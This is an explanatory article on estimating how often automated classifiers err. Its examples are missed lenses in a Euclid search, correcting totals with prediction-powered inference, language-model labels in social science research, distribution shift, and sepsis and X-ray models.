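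The networks lost an estimated 490 definite lenses, although none turned up among the 49,876 random images they had rejected. The estimate uses a standard statistical assumption (the Jeffreys prior), which in effect adds half a lens to the count so that the result is never exactly zero. The most likely number is zero. But each random image represents about 1,200 rejected ones, and the volunteers forwarded only about half of the definite lenses they saw, so finding one definite lens in the sample would have implied about 2,400 in the sky.

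This is why the range goes up to 5,790. If the networks missed that many, recall for definite lenses would be about 42%. The published range for recall is 58% to 81%, but it seems to cover only the middle two thirds of the probability, so the true figure could quite easily lie outside it.

For the combined class, the estimate of 5,300 comes from one probable lens. It also assumes that volunteers spot lenses equally well whether the networks rejected or accepted them. If the rejected lenses are fainter, which seems likely, the volunteers would have overlooked more of them, and the networks would have missed more lenses than estimated.

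The evidence on lenses the volunteers missed is firmer. Experts graded 140 of the 100,687 lowest-scoring images from the first round and found ten probable lenses. At that rate, the full set would contain about 7,200, before a small correction for overlapping images. In the second round, the experts graded 781 images that had scored fairly well but missed the cutoff. Nearly half of these (369) were lenses, including 47 definite ones.

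### How losses multiply from stage to stage

According to these estimates, there were about 30,000 definite and probable lenses to find in the main search area. The networks sent 6,300 of them directly to the experts. The remaining 23,700 had to get past the networks' lower cutoff and then the volunteers. About 78% got past the networks, 61% of those survived the first volunteer round, and 38% of the survivors reached the experts, either immediately or after the second round:

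0.78 × 0.61 × 0.38 = 0.18

So only 18% of the lenses without a direct route reached an expert. Even three good stages that each keep 90% of items will together lose more than a quarter of them. In a real search, the stages also tend to lose the same kinds of item. Faint planted lenses did badly at every human stage, so later stages mostly could not make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

The team used the direct route to guard against this, and it worked well for the clearest lenses, supplying 4,000 of the 4,980 definite lenses found in the main area. Without volunteers, the networks' direct picks had a precision of 74%. Their recall was 21% for the combined class and about 60% for definite lenses alone. The volunteers added another 4,300 lenses, which raised recall for the combined class to 34%.

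The 2026 result of 74% precision at 21% recall is probably a larger improvement than it looks over the 50% at 25% that the networks achieved in the trial. Recall in the trial left out lenses that nobody had found, whereas the 2026 figure includes an estimate of them.

The team set the second-round cutoff according to how many images the experts had time to grade, so it would be unfair to blame the lenses lost in that round on the volunteers' eyesight. The team estimated that the search missed more lenses than the number of non-lenses the experts graded. Even if a missed lens had replaced every non-lens, some lenses would have gone ungraded. A better network would help the team choose which lenses to leave out, but the experts still wouldn't have time to grade them all.

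The problem will get worse as Euclid photographs more of the sky. Holloway and colleagues expect the direct route alone to produce about 65,000 images over the full survey, including 48,000 lenses. Having ten experts grade each image would take about 650,000 judgements. The team thinks it will probably have to automate the final grading, so the grades now used to measure the networks would come from another network.

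### How far the experts can serve as the reference

A recall of 73% means the search found 73% of the lenses that the experts would have called definite if they had looked at all 68 million images. Lenses that the experts fail to recognise do not count as misses.

Holloway and colleagues compared 19 of the experts on the 50 images that the most experts had graded in the calibration search, and found that some were much more willing than others to call an image a definite or probable lens. Possible reasons include experience, tiredness and the vague line between "probable" and "possible". To correct for this, the team compared each expert's grades with the average grade from everyone else, worked out how often that expert gave each grade to each kind of image, and recalculated the results. This corrects for an unusually strict or lenient grader, but not for a mistake that most of the experts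 share.

The line between definite and probable is also partly a matter of choice. Each expert's grade was worth 0 to 3 points. In the early searches, a lens needed an average of 2 to count as definite, but the final catalogue requires 2.5. The change moved some lenses from definite to probable without new evidence. It hardly affected the combined class, so the 34% depends less on this choice than the 73% does.

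For evidence that did not rely on how the images looked, the team fitted physical models of mass and light to the candidates and had experts review the results. At least half of the reviewers doubted that the object was a lens in only 0.4% of definite cases and 4.8% of probable ones. These low rates are reassuring about precision, although the reviewers came from the same group as the graders and often could not agree on whether a model had worked.

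Spectra give stronger evidence, because they can show that the two galaxies are at different distances. Only 20 candidates have such measurements for both galaxies so far. Astronomers took new spectra of 12 candidates, and one that the experts had graded definite appeared not to be a lens. Its arc seemed to be at the same distance as the galaxy in front, though blurring by the atmosphere might explain that result. The planned survey of 10,000 lenses will give a much better measure of how often the experts are right.

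### Checks with known and simulated lenses

The random samples came from the 68 million objects that had passed the first cuts, so they could not show what those cuts had removed. To check that, the team used 549 lenses that earlier searches had reported in the same area and that still looked like lenses in Euclid's sharper images. The first steps lost only eight of them, six because flaws in the images had kept them out of Euclid's list of objects.

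The whole search recovered 290 of the 303 known lenses that experts were sure about (96%), but only 138 of the 246 they considered possible (56%). The 96% is well above the 81% estimated from random samples. Most of the known lenses were found with telescopes on the ground, which mainly find large, bright ones, so *ECLIPSE A* treats 96% as an upper limit. Similarly, the Kepler team's software accepted a higher share of the confirmed planets than of the planted ones.

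The team also planted simulated lenses, but only after the networks' stage. Networks score simulated lenses very differently from real ones, so their recall on planted lenses would have been a poor guide to their recall on real ones. The planted lenses were more useful for testing the human stages, where volunteers and experts together typically recovered fewer than 20% of those whose light was less than about ten times the background noise. Recovery is probably lower still for real lenses in unusual settings, such as merging galaxies, which the simulations were not designed to imitate.

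### What each kind of search can support

A different search from 2025 shows how much depends on the design. O'Ryan and Gómez used AI to look for unusual objects in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. Their tool ranked 99.6 million small images, and people inspected the top 5,000, or about one in every 20,000 images.

This is a sensible way to make discoveries. If a person recognises a strange galaxy that nobody had reported, the find is just as good however many others the tool missed. The inspection can also give the precision of the top 5,000, but checking only flagged items can't show how many unusual objects are further down.

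If the Hubble tool's scores had been calibrated probabilities, adding them up across the uninspected images would have given an estimate of how many unusual objects remained. A random sample of another 5,000 images would have been too small to give a good estimate, since it would contain only two or three unusual objects if they were as rare as lenses. It would probably be more useful to inspect a share of the images just below the cutoff and a smaller share further down, as the Euclid team did in its calibration search. That would show how quickly finds become rarer down the list, though checking the bottom would still require a random sample.

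The 2026 Euclid search allows an estimate, with a wide margin of error, of how many lenses it missed, and it shows fairly clearly where it lost most of the ones it could have kept. But its catalogue is a poor guide to what a typical lens is like. The lenses in it are larger than an earlier forecast predicted, and their background galaxies appear roughly twice as bright. The catalogue contains about eight definite and probable lenses per square degree, close to the 11 detectable ones in the forecast, but *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* calls this match largely coincidental because the search and the forecast picked out substantially different lenses.

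An average over the whole catalogue would therefore describe the lenses that are easiest to see. Astronomers can correct for this by modelling the chance of finding each kind of lens, or they can use only large, bright lenses, since the search probably missed few of those. The gaps matter less for claims about rare types. The catalogue includes 84 candidates in which one galaxy bends the light of two others at different distances behind it. Astronomers knew of about ten before this search.

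## Can totals be trusted when individual labels are not?

Many people who sort a large collection only want a total, such as the number of spiral galaxies in a survey or the share of tweets that complain about a new law. Wrong labels matter less for a total to the extent that false alarms and misses cancel out, but a tool rarely produces equal numbers of both.

### Why a larger collection does not help

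The share of items that a tool flags depends on the prevalence and on both of its error rates:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a quarter of the items in a collection are positive, and a tool has a recall of 92% and a specificity of 90.7%. It correctly flags 23% of all items and wrongly flags another 7%, so it reports 30% when the true share is 25%.

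Running this tool on 100 random items gives roughly 30%, plus or minus nine percentage points, and that range includes the truth. With 10,000 items the margin is 0.9 points, and with a million it is 0.09. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. The tool's own five-point error stays the same, so the intervals from the two larger samples are centered on the wrong number and too narrow to include the truth.

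This happens with good tools on real data. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analysed collections that already had reference labels, on subjects such as deforestation in the Amazon, spiral galaxies and protein structure. In every case, the interval calculated from the tool's raw output missed the true value.

### Correcting the count with known error rates

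If the two error rates are known, people can solve the equation above for the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this for medical screening tests in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false alarms that the tool would produce if there were no positives at all. The bottom line scales up what is left. In the invented collection of ten million items, the tool flags 1.089% of items, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

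(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%

That estimate is exactly right, but it depends on knowing specificity very precisely. If people assume 98.9%, the formula gives −0.012%, or about −1,200 positives, and if they assume 99.1%, it gives more than twice the true number. To get within 50% of the true total, they would need to measure specificity on about 190,000 non-positives.

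For rare classes, starting from the flagged items takes much less checking. The total number of positives equals flagged items × precision / recall, which here is 108,900 × 8.3% / 90%, or about 10,000. A random sample of 400 flagged items gives the precision to within about a third of its value, and the specificity isn't needed. The recall must still be estimated separately, but an error in it changes the total less. If people believed it was 80% instead of 90%, they would estimate about 11,250 positives.

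The correction is also unreliable for weak tools. The formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a J of 0.1 multiplies every error in the numerator by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a study of language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong, recommends reporting J with any corrected figure. Even a high J does not make the correction reliable for rare classes. In the ten-million-item collection, J is 0.89, but the correction still fails if specificity is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

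Comparisons are even less reliable if people measure error rates on one group and apply them to another. In one of Fiedler's tests on biology questions, the judge's J was about 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) borrows error rates in this way. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers' reports were similar, then corrected for the model's mistakes using error rates measured on 164 pairs. None of those 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, and the paper says the rates plausibly hold for such pairs but that this is untested. The rates are also imprecise because so few pairs were checked. The model wrongly judged three of 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, which is consistent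 with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

The formula can't correct a total if the tool flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of automated customer transactions in which a language model checking for defects found none. In such a case the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, however many defects the model missed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues start from a simple identity. The true average over a collection equals the tool's average output minus its average error. The first of these is known almost exactly, because the tool has labelled everything. The second can be estimated from an audit sample:

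corrected share = average of (tool's label) over all items − average of (tool's label − reference label) over the audit sample

With yes-or-no labels, the error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose the tool flags 30% of a very large collection, and people check 500 random items and find 35 false alarms and 10 misses. The average error is (35 − 10) / 500, or 5%, so the corrected share is 30% − 5% = 25%.

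The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the tool's labels / N)

where n is the number of audited items and N the number of items with only the tool's label. When N is in the millions, the second term hardly matters. The variance of the errors is 45/500 − 0.05², or 0.0875, so the margin is 2.6 percentage points.

Without the tool, the 500 reference labels would give a margin of 3.8 points. The tool narrows the margin because it is right on 91% of the audited items, so most of the errors are zero and they vary less than the labels do. Without it, people would need about 1,070 reference labels to get that narrower margin.

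Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the difference estimator. Its main advantage is that it assumes nothing about how good the tool is. A bad tool makes the interval wide, but in large samples the interval still contains the true value about 95% of the time. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed this in simulations and found that an earlier correction method gave valid results only under very strong assumptions.

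The basic version can be worse than having no tool at all, however. In the ten-million-item collection, the tool's errors vary about ten times as much as the true labels, because false alarms far outnumber positives. A later version, known as PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the tool's labels by a weight before using them:

corrected share = average reference label in the audit + weight × (average tool label over all items − average tool label in the audit)

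For a yes-or-no tool and a very large collection, the best weight equals the precision minus the elusion rate. In the example, 115 of the 150 flagged items in the audit are positives, and so are 10 of the 350 unflagged ones, so the weight is 0.77 − 0.03 = 0.74. The whole method then amounts to grouping the audited items by the tool's answer:

0.30 × 115/150 + 0.70 × 10/350 = 0.25

This is the formula for a stratified sample, except that people sort the items into groups after drawing them. The table compares the methods on this example, and every error rate comes from the same 500 audited items.

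| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's count, uncorrected | 30% | close to zero, but wrong |
| 500 reference labels alone | 25% | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 25% | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25% | ±2.6 points |
| The same, with the best weight | 25% | ±2.4 points |

The two main corrections are prediction-powered inference and Rogan-Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance in large samples. Rogan-Gladen is still useful when people know the error rates from elsewhere but have not audited a random sample of the collection itself.

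### How many labels the tool saves

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for planning an audit. With the best weight, and far more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the tool reduces the number of reference labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between its labels and the reference labels. For yes-or-no labels this works out as

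R² = J² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (flagged share × (1 − flagged share))

In the example, R² is 0.61, so 500 labels combined with the tool's output estimate the total about as precisely as 1,280 labels alone. In the ten-million-item collection, R² is 0.07, even though the tool has similar recall and much higher specificity. Most of its flags are false alarms, so they provide little information about the total.

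Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the tool reduced the number of labels needed by very different amounts. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the tool and 449 without it. An analysis of protein structure needed 316 labels instead of 799, but one of health insurance needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses the squared correlation to rank automatic scores for translation quality. A value of 0.4 means people can compare two translation systems with about 40% fewer human ratings.

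More computation can make estimates from the same labels slightly more precise. If a tool is accurate on bright galaxies but poor on faint ones, for example, a single average correction wastes information. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis, 2025) divides the collection into regions and corrects each one separately. On six datasets, this made the intervals 4% to 20% narrower than those from PPI++.

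The same approach can make estimates of a tool's own recall and false-positive rate more precise. In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) first calculate recall from the audited items. They then recalculate it on the audited items and on all items, using a second model's predictions in place of the reference labels, and adjust the first figure by a weighted difference between these two results. With a well-chosen weight, the adjusted estimate is at least as precise in large samples as the audit alone. The second model has to add information, because a tool checked against its own yes-or-no answers would always have a recall of 100%, making the difference zero.

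### What the correction takes for granted

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the audited items must be a random draw from the same population as the rest. If people label only the easy items, the audit will underestimate the average error and the correction will be too small. The method can allow for unequal chances of selection if they are known. But if the chance of getting a label depends on the answer in some unknown way, every method is biased, including using the reference labels alone.

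The tool must also not have been trained on the audited items. A tool usually does better on items it has trained on, so an audit of those items understates its errors on everything else. When Song and colleagues tested this on housing data, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. People who use language models seldom train them, but they do rewrite the instructions until the answers on a labelled set look right. Using that same set for the correction probably has a similar effect. Drawing a fresh audit sample after settling on the instructions avoids the problem.

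The correction doesn't fix mistakes in the reference labels, so if the people labeling the audit items err mostly in one direction, the corrected total will be off in that direction too.

### What happens when labels feed a comparison

Social scientists often use totals to compare groups, for example to see whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A tool's errors can distort such comparisons. If the tool has the same recall and specificity in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J (recall plus specificity minus 1). With a J of 0.8, a true difference of ten points looks like eight, and people may overlook it.

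The problem is more serious when the tool's error rates differ between the two groups. Suppose 20% of the texts in each group are positives and recall is 90% in both, but specificity is 95% in one group and 90% in the other. The tool will flag 22% of the first group and 26% of the second. With 10,000 texts per group, the margin of error on the difference is only 1.2 points, so the groups will seem to differ even though they have the same share of positives.

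Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often language models' labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as detecting hate speech or a writer's stance on an issue, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with the models' labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

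With GPT-4o, the best model tested, the labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in another 4%. The headline figure of 31% wrong conclusions is the average of the two error rates, 26% and 36%. For the smallest models, the figure was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

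Random labels had a false-positive rate of 8%, far lower than GPT-4o's, because random errors are about equally common in both groups and make any difference between them harder to detect. GPT-4o's higher rate suggests that many of its errors depended on which group an item was in.

High accuracy was only a partial safeguard against wrong conclusions. When the task was to find relevant tweets, some labels scored 96% on a combined measure of precision and recall, yet 16% of the conclusions were wrong. In Baumann and colleagues' statistical model, the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions.

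To calculate the 31%, Baumann and colleagues counted a difference as real if it was statistically significant in the human labels, but a result near that threshold could easily have fallen on the other side with a different sample of texts. Errors were most common near the threshold, where false positives reached almost 70%. Two teams of human annotators would probably have had some of these mismatches too. But Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier for the models. They report that the estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

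The study also shows that a researcher could easily cheat by choosing among the 18 models and a few differently worded instructions. They could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. Even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

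### Whether to correct the labels or do without them

Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone led to false positives about 10% of the time. When they added the models' labels without correction, the rate was 30% to 38%. Two correction methods also reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5%.

One of the two was design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues developed for this kind of research. In its simplest form, each text gets a new value:

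corrected label = tool's label + (human label − tool's label) / (chance of selection for the audit)

Texts outside the audit keep the tool's label. If people audit one text in 100 and find that the tool wrongly flagged one of them, that text's corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) × 100, or −99. This number makes no sense as a label for a single text, but it offsets the similar mistakes that the tool probably made on 99 unaudited texts. The average of the corrected labels is essentially the prediction-powered estimate, and researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression. The audit can give texts different chances of selection, as long as each chance is known and none is close to zero.

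The other method, confidence-driven inference, has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. It also weights the model's labels, as PPI++ does.

Both methods missed many more real differences than adding the human labels to the models' labels without correction did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, Baumann and colleagues balanced the two kinds of error best by using those labels alone, which led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. They therefore advise collecting human labels before investing in better models.

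That advice seems sound for small collections but too pessimistic for large ones. A test on 100 labels produces few false positives partly because it rarely detects any difference. If the true shares are 20% and 30%, a comparison with 50 human labels in each group will detect the difference only about one time in five. Adding a tool with an R² of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the number of human labels, which raises the chance to nearly two in five. A comparison using uncorrected labels from a large collection would detect the difference almost every time, but it would also report many differences that do not exist. Correction therefore seems to make differences harder to detect in large part because the uncorrected analysis leaves out some of the uncertainty.

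The datasets were also small, with no more than about 10,000 texts each, and Baumann and colleagues allowed human labels to cover up to 70% of a dataset. At 70%, the tool can provide less than a third of its usual saving, because people have already labelled most of the texts. When people can label only 1,000 items out of ten million, the tool contributes much more. The theoretical guarantee that a well-weighted correction does no worse than human labels alone holds only for large samples, and with 100 labels the weight itself is uncertain. Researchers can first estimate R² from the audit, and if it is close to zero, they may as well analyse the human labels alone.

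Both options still need good human labels. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) points out that in research across many languages, people turn to language models because expert labels are scarce.

### Tests on newer models

The 31% figure is probably too high for today's models, which are much better than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The most relevant newer evidence is about individual labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They labelled the texts themselves and had 13 language models label them using the same instructions. The recent models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with one another. People and models also tended to disagree about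 the same texts, and clearer instructions reduced the disagreement.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a model and a person should not automatically count as the model's mistake. This is a fair objection to studies that treat human labels as the truth, including Baumann and colleagues'. But a tool can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still give a wrong total. Suppose two people disagree on 10% of texts and each says yes on half of those, so their totals are the same. If a model also disagrees with them on 10% but says yes on nine tenths of those, its total is eight points higher than theirs. A comparison between groups can also be wrong if, where the model and people disagree, the model mostly says yes in one group and mostly says no in the other.

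Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when texts have no single right answer. They run several capable models, treat the texts on which the models disagree as ambiguous, and work out how far the result could move depending on how those texts are classified. The range shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out, but it can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

Even with newer models, researchers can still cheat by choosing instructions that give the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 models on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. Some instructions still produced effects that did not exist. The paper proposes that researchers publish their full procedure in advance and then run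 it on the next suitable model to be released, because nobody can have tuned the instructions for that model. This would have prevented about 73% of the false results. In a test planned in advance, six of the seven sets of instructions that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the next, Grok 4.20.

The second question was whether people ate less on the later of two days, which they did about half the time. Thomas and colleagues used only 100 pairs of days and counted any result of 53% or more as false. A model that guessed at random would stay below 53% about 69% of the time, so the 73% is roughly the expected result if none of the tuning carried over. That is encouraging, but the rule only stops researchers from picking a convenient model or set of instructions. The next model may also be biased, and measuring that bias still requires a random sample with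 human labels.

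## Does a measured error rate carry over to new data?

An audit sample estimates the error rate for the collection it came from. Often, though, people have only an earlier error rate, such as one from a vendor, last year's documents or another hospital's patients. Whether they can rely on it depends on how the new data differ from the old.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what stays the same.

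| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of items | The chance that an item with given features is a positive | A legal search covers more long contracts and fewer short emails |
| Label shift | The share of each class | What the items in each class look like | Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms |
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given item | Possibly the mix of items | A court widens its definition of a relevant document |

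Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes but the correct label for a given item does not. The tool is as accurate as before on each kind of item, but its average accuracy falls if hard items become more common. Under label shift, some categories become more common but the items within each category look the same, so recall and specificity carry over but precision does not. Under concept drift, the correct label for the same kind of item changes, and none of these measures is guaranteed to carry over.

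It can be hard to tell whether only the data has changed or whether its relation to the right answer has changed too. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, more of them will leave. A database fault that records some users' activity as zero produces the same drop in recorded listening, but those users are no more likely to leave than before. The fault has changed what a zero means, so the relation between recorded listening and leaving has changed too.

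### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

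Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the alerts were right.

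Part of the gap came from how "sepsis" was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The two evaluations therefore differed in both their patients and what counted as a correct answer, and comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

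Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version from 11 sites. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a pooled value of 0.65.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

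| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but its results still varied a lot between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

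Recall at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42% if the sepsis cases that Wong and colleagues left out count as misses. They excluded patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases there.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) kept the patients and the tool the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. The second version had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 across 198,494 hospital visits, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. That range is almost as wide as the range across Wong and colleagues' four health systems. A buyer who sees only "AUC 0.94" therefore needs to know which definition and which patients the testers used.

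### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A tool can also do well on a test for reasons that do not apply to other data. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that tends to appear with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports on a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, so ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

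The same network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of the 0.931 AUC seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart. Other networks could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network did better on images from those hospitals and worse on images from Indiana.

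Testing at another hospital exposed the problem here, but *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that it may not always do so, because the same shortcut may work in both places. For example, if both hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a tool that recognises portable machines will appear accurate at both.

An average error rate can also hide groups on which a tool does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. Suppose a tool gets 2% of easy cases wrong and 30% of hard ones. Its overall error rate is 4.8% if 10% of cases are hard, but 13.2% at a hospital where 40% are, even though its error rate on each kind of case is the same.

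Dutta and colleagues found a large gap of this kind. When sepsis was defined as it had been in training, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The model could probably rank these patients below the sepsis cases easily, which raised the overall AUC. A doctor who uses the model on admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

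Dutta and colleagues could check because the hospitals had recorded who was admitted, but often nobody has recorded the feature that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing results by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the records developers can most easily get often do not match the groups on which tools fail.

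People can look for such groups by adding finer labels, reading through the errors for patterns, or having software cluster similar items. Clustering can miss such groups because it usually relies on a network's internal description of the images. Training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so this description may omit the difference that causes the errors.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

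Several methods use labelled old items and unlabelled new ones to estimate a tool's accuracy on the new ones. An invented example shows how two of these methods work. A company's tool marks a customer's message as a complaint if it contains the word "refund". People have labelled 1,000 old messages.

| | Contains "refund" | Does not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other messages | 150 | 350 | 500 |
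| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The tool was right about 800 of the 1,000 messages, or 80%. In a new batch of 1,000 messages, only 360 contain "refund", and nobody has labelled any of the batch.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Each old item gets a weight equal to how common its kind is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. Messages with "refund" get 360/600 = 0.6, and the others get 640/400 = 1.6. The estimated accuracy is

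(0.6 × 450 + 1.6 × 350) / 1,000 = 83%

The method also requires the old data to include every kind of item in the new data, because weighting can't correct for a kind that has no labelled examples.

Label-shift correction assumes that complaints and other messages each look the same as before. In the old data, 90% of complaints and 30% of other messages contained "refund". If s is the new share of complaints, then

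0.36 = 0.9 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s)

so s is 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again. The tool is right about 90% of complaints and 70% of other messages, so its estimated accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.

With more than two classes, people can do the same calculation using a full table of which classes the tool confuses. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe an alternative called expectation-maximisation. The software starts with the old class shares, uses them to adjust the tool's probabilities for each new item, averages the results to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This method has usually done better in tests, but it requires the tool's probabilities to be right for every class, not only the most likely one.

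### Why no method works without an assumption

The two methods gave 83% and 72% for the same tool on the same messages. Either could be right.

| In the new batch | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with "refund" | 360 | 360 |
| Complaints among them | 270 | 90 |
| Messages without it | 640 | 640 |
| Complaints among them | 80 | 10 |
| Tool's accuracy | 83% | 72% |

In world A, a message with "refund" is as likely to be a complaint as before. In world B, complaints have become rare but are worded as before. In both worlds, the company sees 360 messages with the word and 640 without it, so it can't tell which world it is in without labels, even if it collects another million messages. If the meaning of the messages could have changed in any way, the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

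*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can work out an arbitrary tool's accuracy on new data without an assumption that determines how the new inputs relate to the right answers. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy without assumptions is as hard as solving the original task.

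If a company knows that either three quarters or one quarter of its flagged messages are complaints, even a million unlabelled messages can't show which is true. Reading and labelling 20 of the flagged messages nearly always would.

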